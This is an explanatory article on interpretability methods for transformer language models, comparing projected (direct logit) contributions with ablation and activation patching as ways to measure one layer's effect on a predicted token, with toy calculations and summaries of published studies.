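# Measuring how much one transformer layer contributes to a predicted token

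## What one layer adds to a prediction

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. It has many layers that run one after another. Measuring how much one layer contributed to a prediction is a basic task in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Researchers usually either multiply the layer's output by the matrix the model uses to score its vocabulary, or replace the output with something else and record how the prediction changes. The two methods often give different results for the same layer, and understanding why requires knowing how a layer's output becomes part of a prediction.

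### From text to the residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. From then on, it keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. Layers change the residual stream only by adding a vector to it, which researchers call "writing" to the stream.

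There are two kinds of layer. An attention layer brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Each of its parallel parts, called heads, computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of what the stream holds there, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward layer) works on one position at a time: a matrix multiplication, a simple non-linear function, then a second matrix multiplication. One attention layer and one MLP layer together form a whole block. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that remains a standard test subject, has 12 blocks and so 24 layers in this sense. (Many papers call the whole block a layer, so a phrase like "removing layer 3" needs a second look.)

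Since every layer only adds, the stream at the end of a model with n blocks is a plain sum:

z = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here e is the embedding, the a's are the attention outputs and the m's are the MLP outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

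It is hard to divide credit for the prediction among the layers because the terms in the sum depend on one another. For example, the model computes a₂ from a stream that already contains a₁ and m₁.

### Normalisation, unembedding and logits

Two steps turn the final stream into scores. The first is a normalisation. As *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains, the stream tends to get longer with depth because each layer adds another vector to it, and something has to bring it back to a standard size. Most current models use RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation:

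RMSNorm(z) = g × z / r(z), with r(z) = √((z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) / d)

Here r(z) is the normaliser, d is the number of entries in the vector, and g is the gain, a learned scale for each entry. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm as an alternative to the older LayerNorm that needs less computation. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries before scaling and adds a learned shift afterwards. Without their learned parts, the two give the same output for any vector whose entries average zero, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) points out. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the families that use RMSNorm.

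In the second step, the model multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so each layer's output makes an identifiable contribution to every logit. But the normaliser r(z) depends on the whole stream, so changing one layer's output also changes the number that divides all the others. In a model with RMSNorm and no bias terms at the end, a larger normaliser shrinks every logit by the same factor, which keeps the ranking of the tokens the same but flattens the probabilities. The logits are therefore an exact sum of layer contributions only if one treats r(z) as a constant.

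### Why researchers centre the logits

A raw logit has no meaningful zero. If a model adds 2 to every logit, softmax multiplies every term by e², the factor cancels, and the probabilities don't change. Three tokens with logits 5, 1 and 1 get the same probabilities as three tokens with logits 7, 3 and 3. So a layer could add a lot to the top token's logit without affecting the prediction, if it added the same amount to every other token's logit.

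For this reason Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, subtract the mean logit over the vocabulary from each token's logit to get the centred logit. In the example, the means are 2.33 and 4.33, and the first token's centred logit is 2.67 both times. Some researchers prefer the difference between the logits of the right token and one chosen wrong token. This removes the common shift equally well, but the result depends on which wrong token they choose.

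A token's centred logit and its probability can move in opposite directions. If three tokens have centred logits of 2, 0 and −2, the first has a probability of about 87%. If the logits change to 3, 3 and −6, the first token's centred logit rises but its probability drops to 50%, because the second token's logit rose even more. On this scale, a layer's "support" for a token is relative to the average over the vocabulary, most of which was never a plausible prediction.

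### One layer, one prompt, one token

Contextual impact is measured for a particular layer, prompt and token. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It measures impact at the last position of the prompt, for the token the model rates most probable. Rushing and Nanda use the token that actually comes next in the text. The choice matters when the model's top prediction is wrong, because a layer that pushed the model toward that prediction has a positive impact under the first convention and may well have a negative one under the second.

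Much of the work on layer importance measures a layer's average effect over a sample of text rather than its contribution to one prediction. To shrink a model, engineers rank its blocks, for instance by how much worse the model predicts the sample when each block is missing, and delete those that seem to matter least. In *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models*, Wee, Park and Lee (2025) checked how well one deletion list serves different tasks. When they changed a single entry in a list for LLaMA 3.1-8B, deleting block 29 instead of block 30, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 62.2% to 38.0%. Accuracy on two other commonsense tests hardly changed or rose a little.

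Wee and colleagues suggest that the two blocks hold knowledge relevant to different tasks. That may be right, but the accuracies of 62.2 and 38.0 add up to almost exactly 100, which would also happen if the model answered "yes" to nearly every question with one block removed and "no" to nearly every question with the other removed. The logits of "yes" and "no" on individual questions could distinguish these explanations, which accuracy alone cannot do. *TELL-TALE* (2025), another deletion study, reports a similar dependence on the task. Removing early layers brought accuracy on commonsense questions close to zero, but removing layer 3 of a LLaMA model improved its results on GSM8K-Hard, a set of math word problems.

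One layer's effect can be larger on a single prompt. Given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, replaced the first MLP layer's output at the last position with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", and "Yahoo" dropped to rank 95. Across 500 such pairs of factual prompts, the first MLP layer was the most influential of the model's 24 attention and MLP layers by their measure. On prompts that require the model to copy a name from earlier in the sentence, the tenth of the twelve attention layers ranks near the top instead.

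An average can also hide a component that matters a lot, but rarely. Averaged over all the text, an attention head that determines the prediction for one token in a hundred looks much like a head that never has any effect. Rushing and Nanda ran the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text and found that individual heads write strongly toward the correct next token on only a small share of those tokens. They then studied each head on the 2% of tokens where it wrote most, because its behaviour on the rest was largely noise.

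### Direct and total effect

One can project a layer's output through the unembedding matrix to see what the layer added toward a token in a given context. One can also rerun the model with that output replaced to see what the prediction would have been without the layer.

The answers can differ because a layer's output has more than one route to the prediction. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the smallest case, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Ignoring normalisation, and with W for the unembedding matrix, its logits are

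attention × W + MLP(attention + embedding) × W + embedding × W

The attention output goes straight to the unembedding matrix and is also part of the input from which the MLP computes its output.

For a model of any depth, picture a diagram with three nodes. The first is the output of the layer in question, the second stands for all later layers together, and the third is the token's centred logit. One arrow runs from the layer straight to the logit. A second arrow runs from the layer to the later layers, and a third from the later layers to the logit. McGrath and colleagues take their definitions from causal inference, where "do" means forcing a variable to a value whatever its usual causes would have made it. Write Y for the logit and "clean" for the values in the model's ordinary, undisturbed run:

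total effect = Y(do: layer = new value) − Y(clean)

direct effect = Y(do: layer = new value, later layers = clean values) − Y(clean)

For the total effect, the later layers recompute their outputs from the altered stream, so the change travels along all three arrows. Holding the later layers at their clean values leaves only the straight arrow, which gives the direct effect. If the layer supported the token and the new value is neutral, the direct effect is negative. The total effect is usually negative too, though the later layers can shrink it or even turn it positive. The loss on removal is the total effect with its sign reversed, so it is positive when removing the layer lowers the token's score.

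The definition of the direct effect doesn't specify how to treat the final normaliser, which also responds to the change. McGrath and colleagues hold it at its clean value along with everything else. The logits are then a sum over layers, so the direct effect and the indirect effect, which arrives through the later layers, add up exactly to the total effect. If the normaliser is allowed to change, as it does in a real rerun, its change adds a further difference.

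A layer's output can also affect the prediction directly only at the last token position. Anything the layer writes at an earlier position has to pass through a later attention layer first, so its direct effect is zero by construction, however much the model relies on it. Direct effect can also miss what an early layer contributes through later ones. Suppose an early layer marks that the sentence calls for the name of a city, and a later layer uses the mark to produce "Paris". The early layer may write nothing toward "Paris" itself, but without it the model might never produce the word.

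### A model small enough to compute by hand

An invented model with three tokens and a three-dimensional stream shows how the two effects separate. Its unembedding matrix is the identity and its gain is 1, so each entry of the normalised stream is one token's logit. Its layers are, in order, attention layer A, attention layer B and MLP layer M. Layer A writes an amount a toward the first token, and a = 6 in the clean run.

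| Component | What it writes | In the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Attention layer A | (a, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |
| Attention layer B | (3 − a/3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| MLP layer M | (−a/3, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) |
| Final stream (sum) | (3 + a/3, 1, 1) | (5, 1, 1) |

Both later layers respond to A. The more A writes toward the first token, the less B adds to it, and M writes against that token by a third of what A wrote. These responses are simple formulas in a, whereas in a real transformer they would come from learned weights acting on a normalised copy of the stream.

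In the clean run, the normaliser is √((25 + 1 + 1)/3) = √9 = 3, and the logits are 5/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Their mean is 7/9, so the centred logits are 8/9 (0.889) for the first token and −4/9 (−0.444) for each of the other two. Softmax gives the first token a probability of about 65%.

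## Measuring a layer by what it writes toward the token

In the invented three-token model, the first token ends with a centred logit of 0.889. The final stream is a sum, so we can split that logit into the amount each term contributes. The amount from one layer is its projected contribution, also called direct logit attribution. A single ordinary run of the model gives this score for every layer, and the scores add up to the logit the model produced. They describe the network in its normal state, since the researcher removes nothing to get them.

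### The logit lens

The method grew out of the logit lens, which McGrath and colleagues trace to a 2020 analysis of GPT-2 by the blogger nostalgebraist. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the stream after an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. Doing this after every layer gives logits, and so a tentative prediction, at each depth.

In GPT-2, these readings often make sense well before the last layer. The earliest may be nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, but by the middle layers the model's final prediction is usually among the top candidates. Some predictions take longer to emerge. For example, when a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word becomes the top candidate only in the last few layers.

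The architecture doesn't guarantee that the lens will give readable results. A network could make the same predictions while rotating the stream's coordinates at every layer, and the lens would then produce gibberish. The coordinates tend to stay similar across layers because each layer only adds a vector to the stream, but the results for early and middle layers are still poor in some models.

A lens reading at a given depth covers the embedding and every layer up to that point, so it can show when a prediction forms but can't attribute it to one layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the logit lens and direct logit attribution as separate tools, the first for the whole stream and the second for one layer's output. But Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, use "logit lens" for both.

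### From the final stream to a score for one layer

McGrath and colleagues derive the projected contribution by writing the final stream z as a sum. They list only the attention and MLP outputs, but the sum must also include the embedding e, or the scores won't add up to the logit. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) includes the embedding.

The logits split up in the same way only if the normaliser r(z) is constant. So one runs the model, records the value of r(z), and from then on keeps it at that value, r*. This changes nothing in the clean run, since r* is the number the model really divided by. With g for the gain and W for the unembedding matrix, the logits are now a sum with one entry for each term:

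logits = (g × e)W / r* + (g × a₁)W / r* + (g × m₁)W / r* + …

Each entry is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can centre each list separately by subtracting its own mean. The last step is to read off the score of the token in question. For any vector x in the sum, call the result C(x):

C(x) = (g × x) · (w − w̄) / r*

Here w is the token's column in the unembedding matrix, w̄ is the average of all the columns, and the dot denotes the dot product. C(x) measures how far x points in the direction that raises this token's logit above the vocabulary average. That direction is the same for every layer, so after the one run, each further layer requires only one dot product.

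The measurement needs two adjustments for a model with LayerNorm. First, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, which can be done separately for each layer's output. Second, its learned shift adds a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of the text. This amount doesn't come from any layer, so it needs its own term in the sum.

In the toy model, the gain is 1, the unembedding matrix is the identity and r* is 3. Attention layer A writes (6, 0, 0), which becomes logits of 2, 0 and 0 after dividing by r*. Their mean is 0.667, so A's projected contribution to the first token is 1.333. The same steps give 0.222 for attention layer B, −0.444 for MLP layer M and −0.222 for the embedding, which raises the logits of the other two tokens. The four contributions add up to 0.889.

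### Why subtracting lens readings gives other numbers

It might seem that one could get a layer's contribution from the logit lens by taking the reading just after the layer and subtracting the reading just before it. The stream changes by exactly the layer's output, after all. But the lens normalises each reading by the length of the stream at that depth, and the result is different:

| Component | Projected contribution | Change in lens reading |
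|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.222 | −0.816 (first reading) |
| Attention layer A | 1.333 | 1.753 |
| Attention layer B | 0.222 | 0.034 |
| MLP layer M | −0.444 | −0.081 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 0.889 | 0.889 |

Write s for the stream before the layer and x for the layer's output, and let c(x) be the contribution before any division, (g × x) · (w − w̄). Then:

change in reading = c(s + x) / r(s + x) − c(s) / r(s)

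= c(x) / r(s + x) + c(s) × (1 / r(s + x) − 1 / r(s))

The projected contribution is c(x) / r*. The change in the lens reading divides the layer's output by a different normaliser and adds a second term for the rescaling of everything already in the stream. For layer B, the stream goes from (6, 1, 1) to (7, 1, 1) and the normaliser rises from 3.559 to 4.123. B's own output adds 0.162 at the new scale, but the rescaling takes 0.128 off the support that A had built up, so the lens reading rises by 0.034.

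Both columns have the same total, so a correct total is not evidence that a method has divided it correctly among the layers. If every reading used the final normaliser of 3, subtracting each reading from the next would give exactly the projected contributions.

### Projection as a direct effect

The projected contribution also answers a causal question. Suppose one replaces a layer's output x with a baseline b, keeps every later layer at its clean output and keeps the normaliser at r*. The final stream is then z − x + b. Because C is linear, the token's centred logit becomes

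C(z − x + b) = C(z) − C(x) + C(b)

The clean logit is C(z), so the token loses C(x) − C(b). With a baseline of zero, C(b) is zero and the loss is C(x), the projected contribution. The dot product therefore gives the result of an intervention that nobody had to carry out. (McGrath and colleagues write that with a zero baseline the projection equals the direct effect, though strictly the sign is reversed.)

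The extra term C(b) is the baseline's own projected contribution. If the replacement for A were (3, 0, 0) instead of zero, the baseline would contribute 0.667 to the first token, and the loss would be 0.667 instead of 1.333. McGrath and colleagues took their replacements from other prompts and argue that the term is usually negligible, because a well-chosen replacement shouldn't contribute to this prompt's token. In their runs, the replacements contributed roughly zero on average, but individual contributions varied a lot.

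One can also measure a direct effect by intervening. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes a simple method, which subtracts the component's output from the stream just before the final normalisation and adds its output from another run. The change affects no later layer, but it does affect the final normalisation, which is where this measurement differs from the projection.

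### What fixing the normaliser leaves out

Removing A from the toy model while B and M keep their clean outputs changes the final stream from (5, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1). With the normaliser fixed at 3, the first token's centred logit falls from 0.889 to −0.444, a loss of 1.333, which matches the derivation. But the new stream is much shorter, and its own normaliser is 1. If the model recomputes the normaliser, the centred logit falls to −1.333 and the loss is 2.222, because the token's logit is now below average and dividing by 1 instead of 3 triples the deficit.

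For the other two layers, the projection overstates the effect instead. Removing B and recomputing the normaliser lowers the token's logit by only 0.072, compared with a projected 0.222, because the stream gets shorter and the normaliser scales up the remaining support. Removing M raises the logit by 0.081 instead of the projected 0.444. The layers' recomputed losses also no longer sum to the logit. Together with the embedding's −0.266, they total 1.948, more than twice the logit.

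Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each attention head, they compared the projected contribution to the correct token with the direct effect of subtracting the head's output and recomputing the normaliser. The average difference was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model while replacing its normalisers, one at a time, with fixed numbers. In that copy the difference was exactly zero, as it must be when nothing between the stream and the logits is non-linear. In a copy fine-tuned for the same amount with its LayerNorm kept, the difference was 58%.

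A small change in scale is enough to make the projection wrong by half. Take a token with a centred logit of 10 and a head whose output is a tenth as long as the final stream and at right angles to the rest of the stream. Removing the head lowers the normaliser by about 0.5%, which adds about 0.05 to the remaining logit. If the head wrote 5 toward the token, that 0.05 hardly matters. If it wrote 0.1, the real direct loss is only half the projected one. Most heads write little toward any given token, so an average over all heads probably overstates the projection's error for the few that write a lot. A whole layer's output is usually longer than a single head's, though, so removing it can change the normaliser more. Baroni and colleagues' formulas also leave the logits uncentred, so part of the 49% may be a shift common to all tokens, which has no effect on the prediction.

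A layer's projected contribution is an exact share of the token's clean logit, but only an estimate of how much that logit would fall without the layer's direct path.

### Cost and fine detail

The main practical argument for projection is its price. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls intervention the "gold standard" for finding which components matter and describes it as "rigorously causal but computationally intensive". Removing each layer of GPT-2 small in turn takes 24 extra runs for one prompt. The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied has 32 blocks, so 64 layers. With 15 replacement values for each layer, as in their method, and the 1,209 prompts in their dataset, a full set of ablations comes to about 1.16 million runs. The projected contributions need 1,209. (Each ablated run can start from the altered layer, which saves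 about half the work, but the difference is still enormous.)

The scores can also be split into smaller parts, because anything that is a sum inside a layer remains a sum after projection. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, and each head's output is a sum over the positions it reads from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses this to calculate how much each of two stretches of the prompt adds to a token's logit through the attention heads. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits the difference between the logits of "verify" and "assume" in the small model Qwen3.5-2B, both by component and by feature, where a feature is a learned direction that stands in for many tokens at once. Ablation would need a separate run for each part, and the results might not add up to the effect of ablating the whole layer.

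An MLP layer likewise divides into neurons, each of which writes a fixed vector scaled by how active it is. Hanna and colleagues used this to study how one MLP layer of GPT-2 small compares numbers. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model gives most of its probability to two-digit endings above 32. None of the layer's 3,072 neurons can favour "any year after this one" by itself, because a neuron's activity only scales a fixed pattern of scores. When they added up the projected contributions of the ten most important neurons, the total roughly reproduced the comparison, and the pattern became sharper when they included the top 100 or 200.

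### Checks against intervention

Hanna and colleagues also checked the projection against interventions. They used path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes. On the direct route to the logits, they replaced the component's output with the one it produces when the start year ends in 01, while later layers still received the original output. This measures a direct effect against a non-zero baseline, with the normaliser recomputed.

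The 12 MLP layers are numbered from 0 to 11. In the projection, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after the start year and lower the rest, and MLP 11 raises roughly the 50 years after it. MLP 8 has no such pattern, which suggests that it doesn't write the comparison into the logits itself. Path patching gave consistent results. Performance was measured as the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. Patching MLP 8's direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, whereas patching its routes through later MLP layers lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, the reductions were 56% and 16%, respectively.

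Hanna and colleagues compared the projections of individual neurons in MLP 10 with their patched direct effects, and found essentially identical patterns that differed only in magnitude. They report the same result for whole MLP layers and attention heads. The magnitudes were unlikely to match, because the projections multiplied outputs by the unembedding matrix without dividing by the normaliser, and the patched values also include the baseline's own contribution. The check therefore supports using projections to identify which years a component favours in this model, but it doesn't test the size of the scores in logits.

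*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tests whether removing attention heads with a high projected contribution harms a model's answers. It looks for heads that fetch an answer from a long text when the question and the relevant passage share few words, and scores them by how much they write toward the answer from that passage, compared with the rest of the text. Removing the top-scoring heads made the models' answers worse. This test could seem circular, since removing heads that write toward the answer is bound to lower its logit. As a control, the experiment removed heads that also write strongly toward the answer but draw mostly on other parts of the text. The answers stayed about as good as after removing heads at random.

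That deals with the circularity, but it counts against treating a large projected contribution as a sign of importance. The control heads had large contributions, and the models did well enough without them. This may be partly because performance was measured by the overlap between the finished answer and a reference text, and an answer's logit can drop somewhat without changing what the model writes.

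*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) is even less favourable to projection. It studies a transformer trained for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points, and looks for a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task alone. Circuits chosen by projected contribution were consistently larger than circuits chosen by patching, across several mathematical operators. Projection ranks the components but gives no natural point at which to stop adding them, and the paper describes its own cut-off as arbitrary.

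*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, on five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. It studied written solutions to mathematics problems in which a model gets one plus or minus sign wrong but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The researchers replayed 3,253 solutions, including correct ones, and projected each MLP layer's output onto the difference between the logits of the two signs. In all five models, they found late layers that write strongly toward one of the signs. The same layers wrote both the correct and the incorrect signs. The scores also showed that models get the sign wrong in different ways. In Llama-3.3-70B, the MLP layer numbered 79 (of 80) supports whichever sign the model is about to write. In Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 75 pushes toward a minus even when the model goes on to write a plus, and layer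 77 pushes in the opposite direction.

Agarwal and colleagues then tried to change the signs by subtracting a single "sign direction" from the residual stream. On calculus problems, this flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B but almost none in Phi-4, although the projection had placed the decision just as late in both networks. Phi-4's projected contributions were spread over about 15 layers instead of a few, and the sign it wrote typically led the other by 17.8 logits, a much larger gap to overcome. The intervention shifts the whole stream rather than removing any one layer, so its weak effect on Phi-4 doesn't mean the projected contributions were wrong. But knowing which layers write toward a token isn't enough to predict how the model will respond to an intervention.

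## Measuring a layer by replacing its output

The projected contribution leaves out a layer's effect through later layers. To include that effect, researchers use ablation, which means replacing the layer's output and rerunning the model. When the replacement comes from a run on another prompt, researchers often call this activation patching.

### The case for intervening

McGrath and colleagues remark that it seems reasonable to define a component's importance as the drop in performance after its removal. If a prediction survives the removal of a layer, the model could make it without that layer, even if the layer's output added a lot to the token's logit. The control heads in the long-text retrieval experiment were dispensable in this sense.

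Ablation also measures what a layer contributes to the token through later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers of their Chinchilla model, the total effects were large and the direct effects almost zero, so a ranking by projection would put those layers near the bottom. Projection also misses the effect of anything a layer writes at an earlier token position, which ablation includes.

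Ablation also doesn't require anyone to interpret a layer's output in terms of the vocabulary. Token scores computed from that output mean little if it is a signal for a later layer, but ablation can still measure its effect on the prediction. It would work just as well in a network that rotated its coordinates at every layer.

### The procedure

For one layer, one prompt and one token, the measurement has five steps:

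1. Run the model on the prompt. This is the clean run.
2. Choose the token, usually the one the model rates most probable, and record its centred logit.
3. Run the model on the same prompt again, but replace the layer's output with the baseline.
4. Let every later layer, the final normalisation and the unembedding recompute from the altered stream.
5. Record the centred logit of the same token, even if another token now ranks first, and subtract it from the clean value.

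The result is the loss on removal. If the baseline is a random draw, one repeats steps 3 to 5 with several draws and averages the losses. With Y for the token's centred logit and b for the baseline:

loss on removal = Y(clean) − Y(do: layer = b)

This is the total effect with its sign reversed. The total effect is defined by comparing two interventions, setting the layer to b and setting it to its clean value, but the second changes nothing and so gives Y(clean). McGrath and colleagues report the total effect itself, so a layer that supports the token has a negative score in their ablation results and a positive score in their projections.

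In the toy model, suppose we replace attention layer A's output, a, with a baseline of zero. Attention layer B then writes 3 toward the first token instead of 1, and MLP layer M writes nothing instead of −2. The final stream becomes (3, 1, 1), and its normaliser is √(11/3), or 1.915. The logits are 1.567, 0.522 and 0.522, so the first token's centred logit is 0.696. It was 0.889 in the clean run, so the loss on removal is 0.193. This is far less than A's projected contribution of 1.333 because the changes in B and M make up for most of what A had written.

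No later layer reacts to B or M, so their losses are still the 0.072 for B and −0.081 for M found by recomputing only the normaliser. The three losses add up to 0.184, but the clean logit is 0.889. Each loss measures the effect of a separate removal, so the losses can't be treated as shares of a total.

### Where the idea comes from

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for separating the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues explain it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) with the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Aspirin is the mediator, and the analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin.

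In a language model, an edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Changing "nurse" to "man" lowers "she" to 2.4% and raises "he" to 31.5%. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, Vig and colleagues keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man".

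Their terms can confuse readers of later papers. They call the effect of editing the prompt the total effect, and the effect of replacing the neuron the indirect effect. McGrath and colleagues start from the component instead of the prompt, so they call the effect of the same replacement the component's total effect.

Vig and colleagues also intervened on whole layers. They gave GPT-2 small sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and replaced the attention weights of all the heads in one layer at a time. Most of the effect came from the middle layers. Changing 10 of the model's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them. The effect was not concentrated this way in a copy with random weights, so the concentration must come from training.

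### What to replace, and at which positions

"Removing a layer" can mean removing an attention layer, an MLP layer or a whole block. Removing only the attention layer leaves the MLP layer in the same block running on the altered stream. The loss for a block needn't equal the sum of the losses for its two parts. If B and M form a block in the toy model, removing both leaves a stream of (6, 1, 1) and gives a loss of −0.048, while their separate losses add up to −0.009. The normaliser alone causes this difference, because M's output doesn't depend on B.

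It is easy to replace too much by mistake, because in many code libraries a block returns the whole residual stream after the block, rather than only the vectors the block added. Replacing that value also replaces the embedding and everything the earlier layers wrote. The experiment is still legitimate, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with it before moving to finer components. But it measures how much information the stream holds at that depth, not what one block contributed.

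The position at which the output is replaced matters at least as much. McGrath and colleagues replace a layer's output only at the last token of the prompt. Suppose an early MLP layer retrieves facts about the Eiffel Tower at the word "Tower", and a later attention layer carries them to the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in". Replacing the MLP layer's output at "in" doesn't change what it retrieved at "Tower", so the loss could be close to zero even though the prediction of "Paris" depends on the layer.

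Replacing the output at every position would detect this dependence, but it would also disrupt how the layer handles every other word, so the loss might reflect general damage to the model's processing of the sentence. Replacing one position at a time is more informative because it shows the effect of each layer at each position, but it takes 480 runs for a 20-token prompt and the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. A single number for "the layer's impact" therefore needs to be reported with the positions it covers. If only the output at the last position is replaced, the number measures only what the layer did there.

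### Corrupted into clean, or clean into corrupted

When the replacement comes from a second prompt, the experiment can run in two directions. Take "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. One can insert a layer's output from the corrupted run into the clean run and see whether "Rome" loses support. Or one can insert its clean output into the corrupted run and see whether "Rome" gains support. Researchers call the first noising and the second denoising. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write the two side by side, which in the notation used here is:

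noising = Y(clean prompt, clean layer output) − Y(clean prompt, corrupted layer output)

denoising = Y(corrupted prompt, clean layer output) − Y(corrupted prompt, corrupted layer output)

Noising tests whether the layer's output is necessary for the prediction, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The rest of the network differs between the two experiments, so they can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. If C needs both inputs, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone changes nothing, but restoring A alone restores the behaviour.

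Denoising also favours late layers. In another of their examples, an attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output in a corrupted run is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already includes the effect of the information the head copied. Restoring only the head's output does not bring back "Prize" if "Peace" is also corrupted. Noising, by contrast, detects both the head and the neuron.

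The loss on removal is a noising measurement because it starts from the ordinary run of the prompt, so it is the natural way to measure what one layer contributed in that context. It works poorly when either of two components would be enough, because removing only one then changes little. Many published patching results use denoising and therefore don't measure the loss on removal.

### How the output measure changes the ranking

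Common alternatives to the centred logit recorded in step 5 are the difference between two tokens' logits, the token's log-probability, and the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares the whole probability distribution before and after the replacement. To calculate the KL divergence, one multiplies each token's clean probability by the logarithm of its clean probability divided by its new one, and adds up the results. It is never negative, and it is zero if the distribution didn't change.

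An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. A model has four tokens in its vocabulary, "Paris", "Rome", "the" and "a", and "Paris" is its top prediction. Layer P supports city names in general, layer Q holds "Rome" down, and layer R raises "Rome" at the expense of "the". The second column lists the four centred logits, and the others give the loss under each measure:

| Layer removed | Centred logits | Centred logit of "Paris" | "Paris" minus "Rome" | Log-probability of "Paris" | KL divergence |
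|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0, −1, −1 | – | – | – | – |
| P | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.049 |
| Q | 1.75, 0.75, −1.25, −1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.173 | 0.063 |
| R | 2, −1, 0, −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.069 |

P ranks first by centred logit, Q by logit difference and log-probability, and R by KL divergence. Each ranking is correct for what its metric measures. P raises the logit of "Paris" a lot relative to the average token, but not relative to "Rome". R has no effect on the probability of "Paris", but it changes the rest of the distribution more than P or Q does.

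Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found disagreements of this kind in real models. They restored clean MLP outputs in corrupted runs of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, one token position at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. The last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the effect of the tokens in the middle of the name when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The first ratio suggests that the MLP layers contribute mainly at the end of the name, while the second gives little support for that conclusion.

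Measuring the change in probability can also miss a component that lowers the score of the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the score of "Mary" in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In their corrupted run, the right name had a probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was less than the cut-off of 0.027, so it went undetected. The logit difference has no lower limit, and they detected both heads when they used it.

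Ablation from a clean run has the opposite problem. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, removing a layer that lowers the token's logit can raise that probability by 0.01 at most. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that log-probability also flattens out near a probability of 1. They also point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

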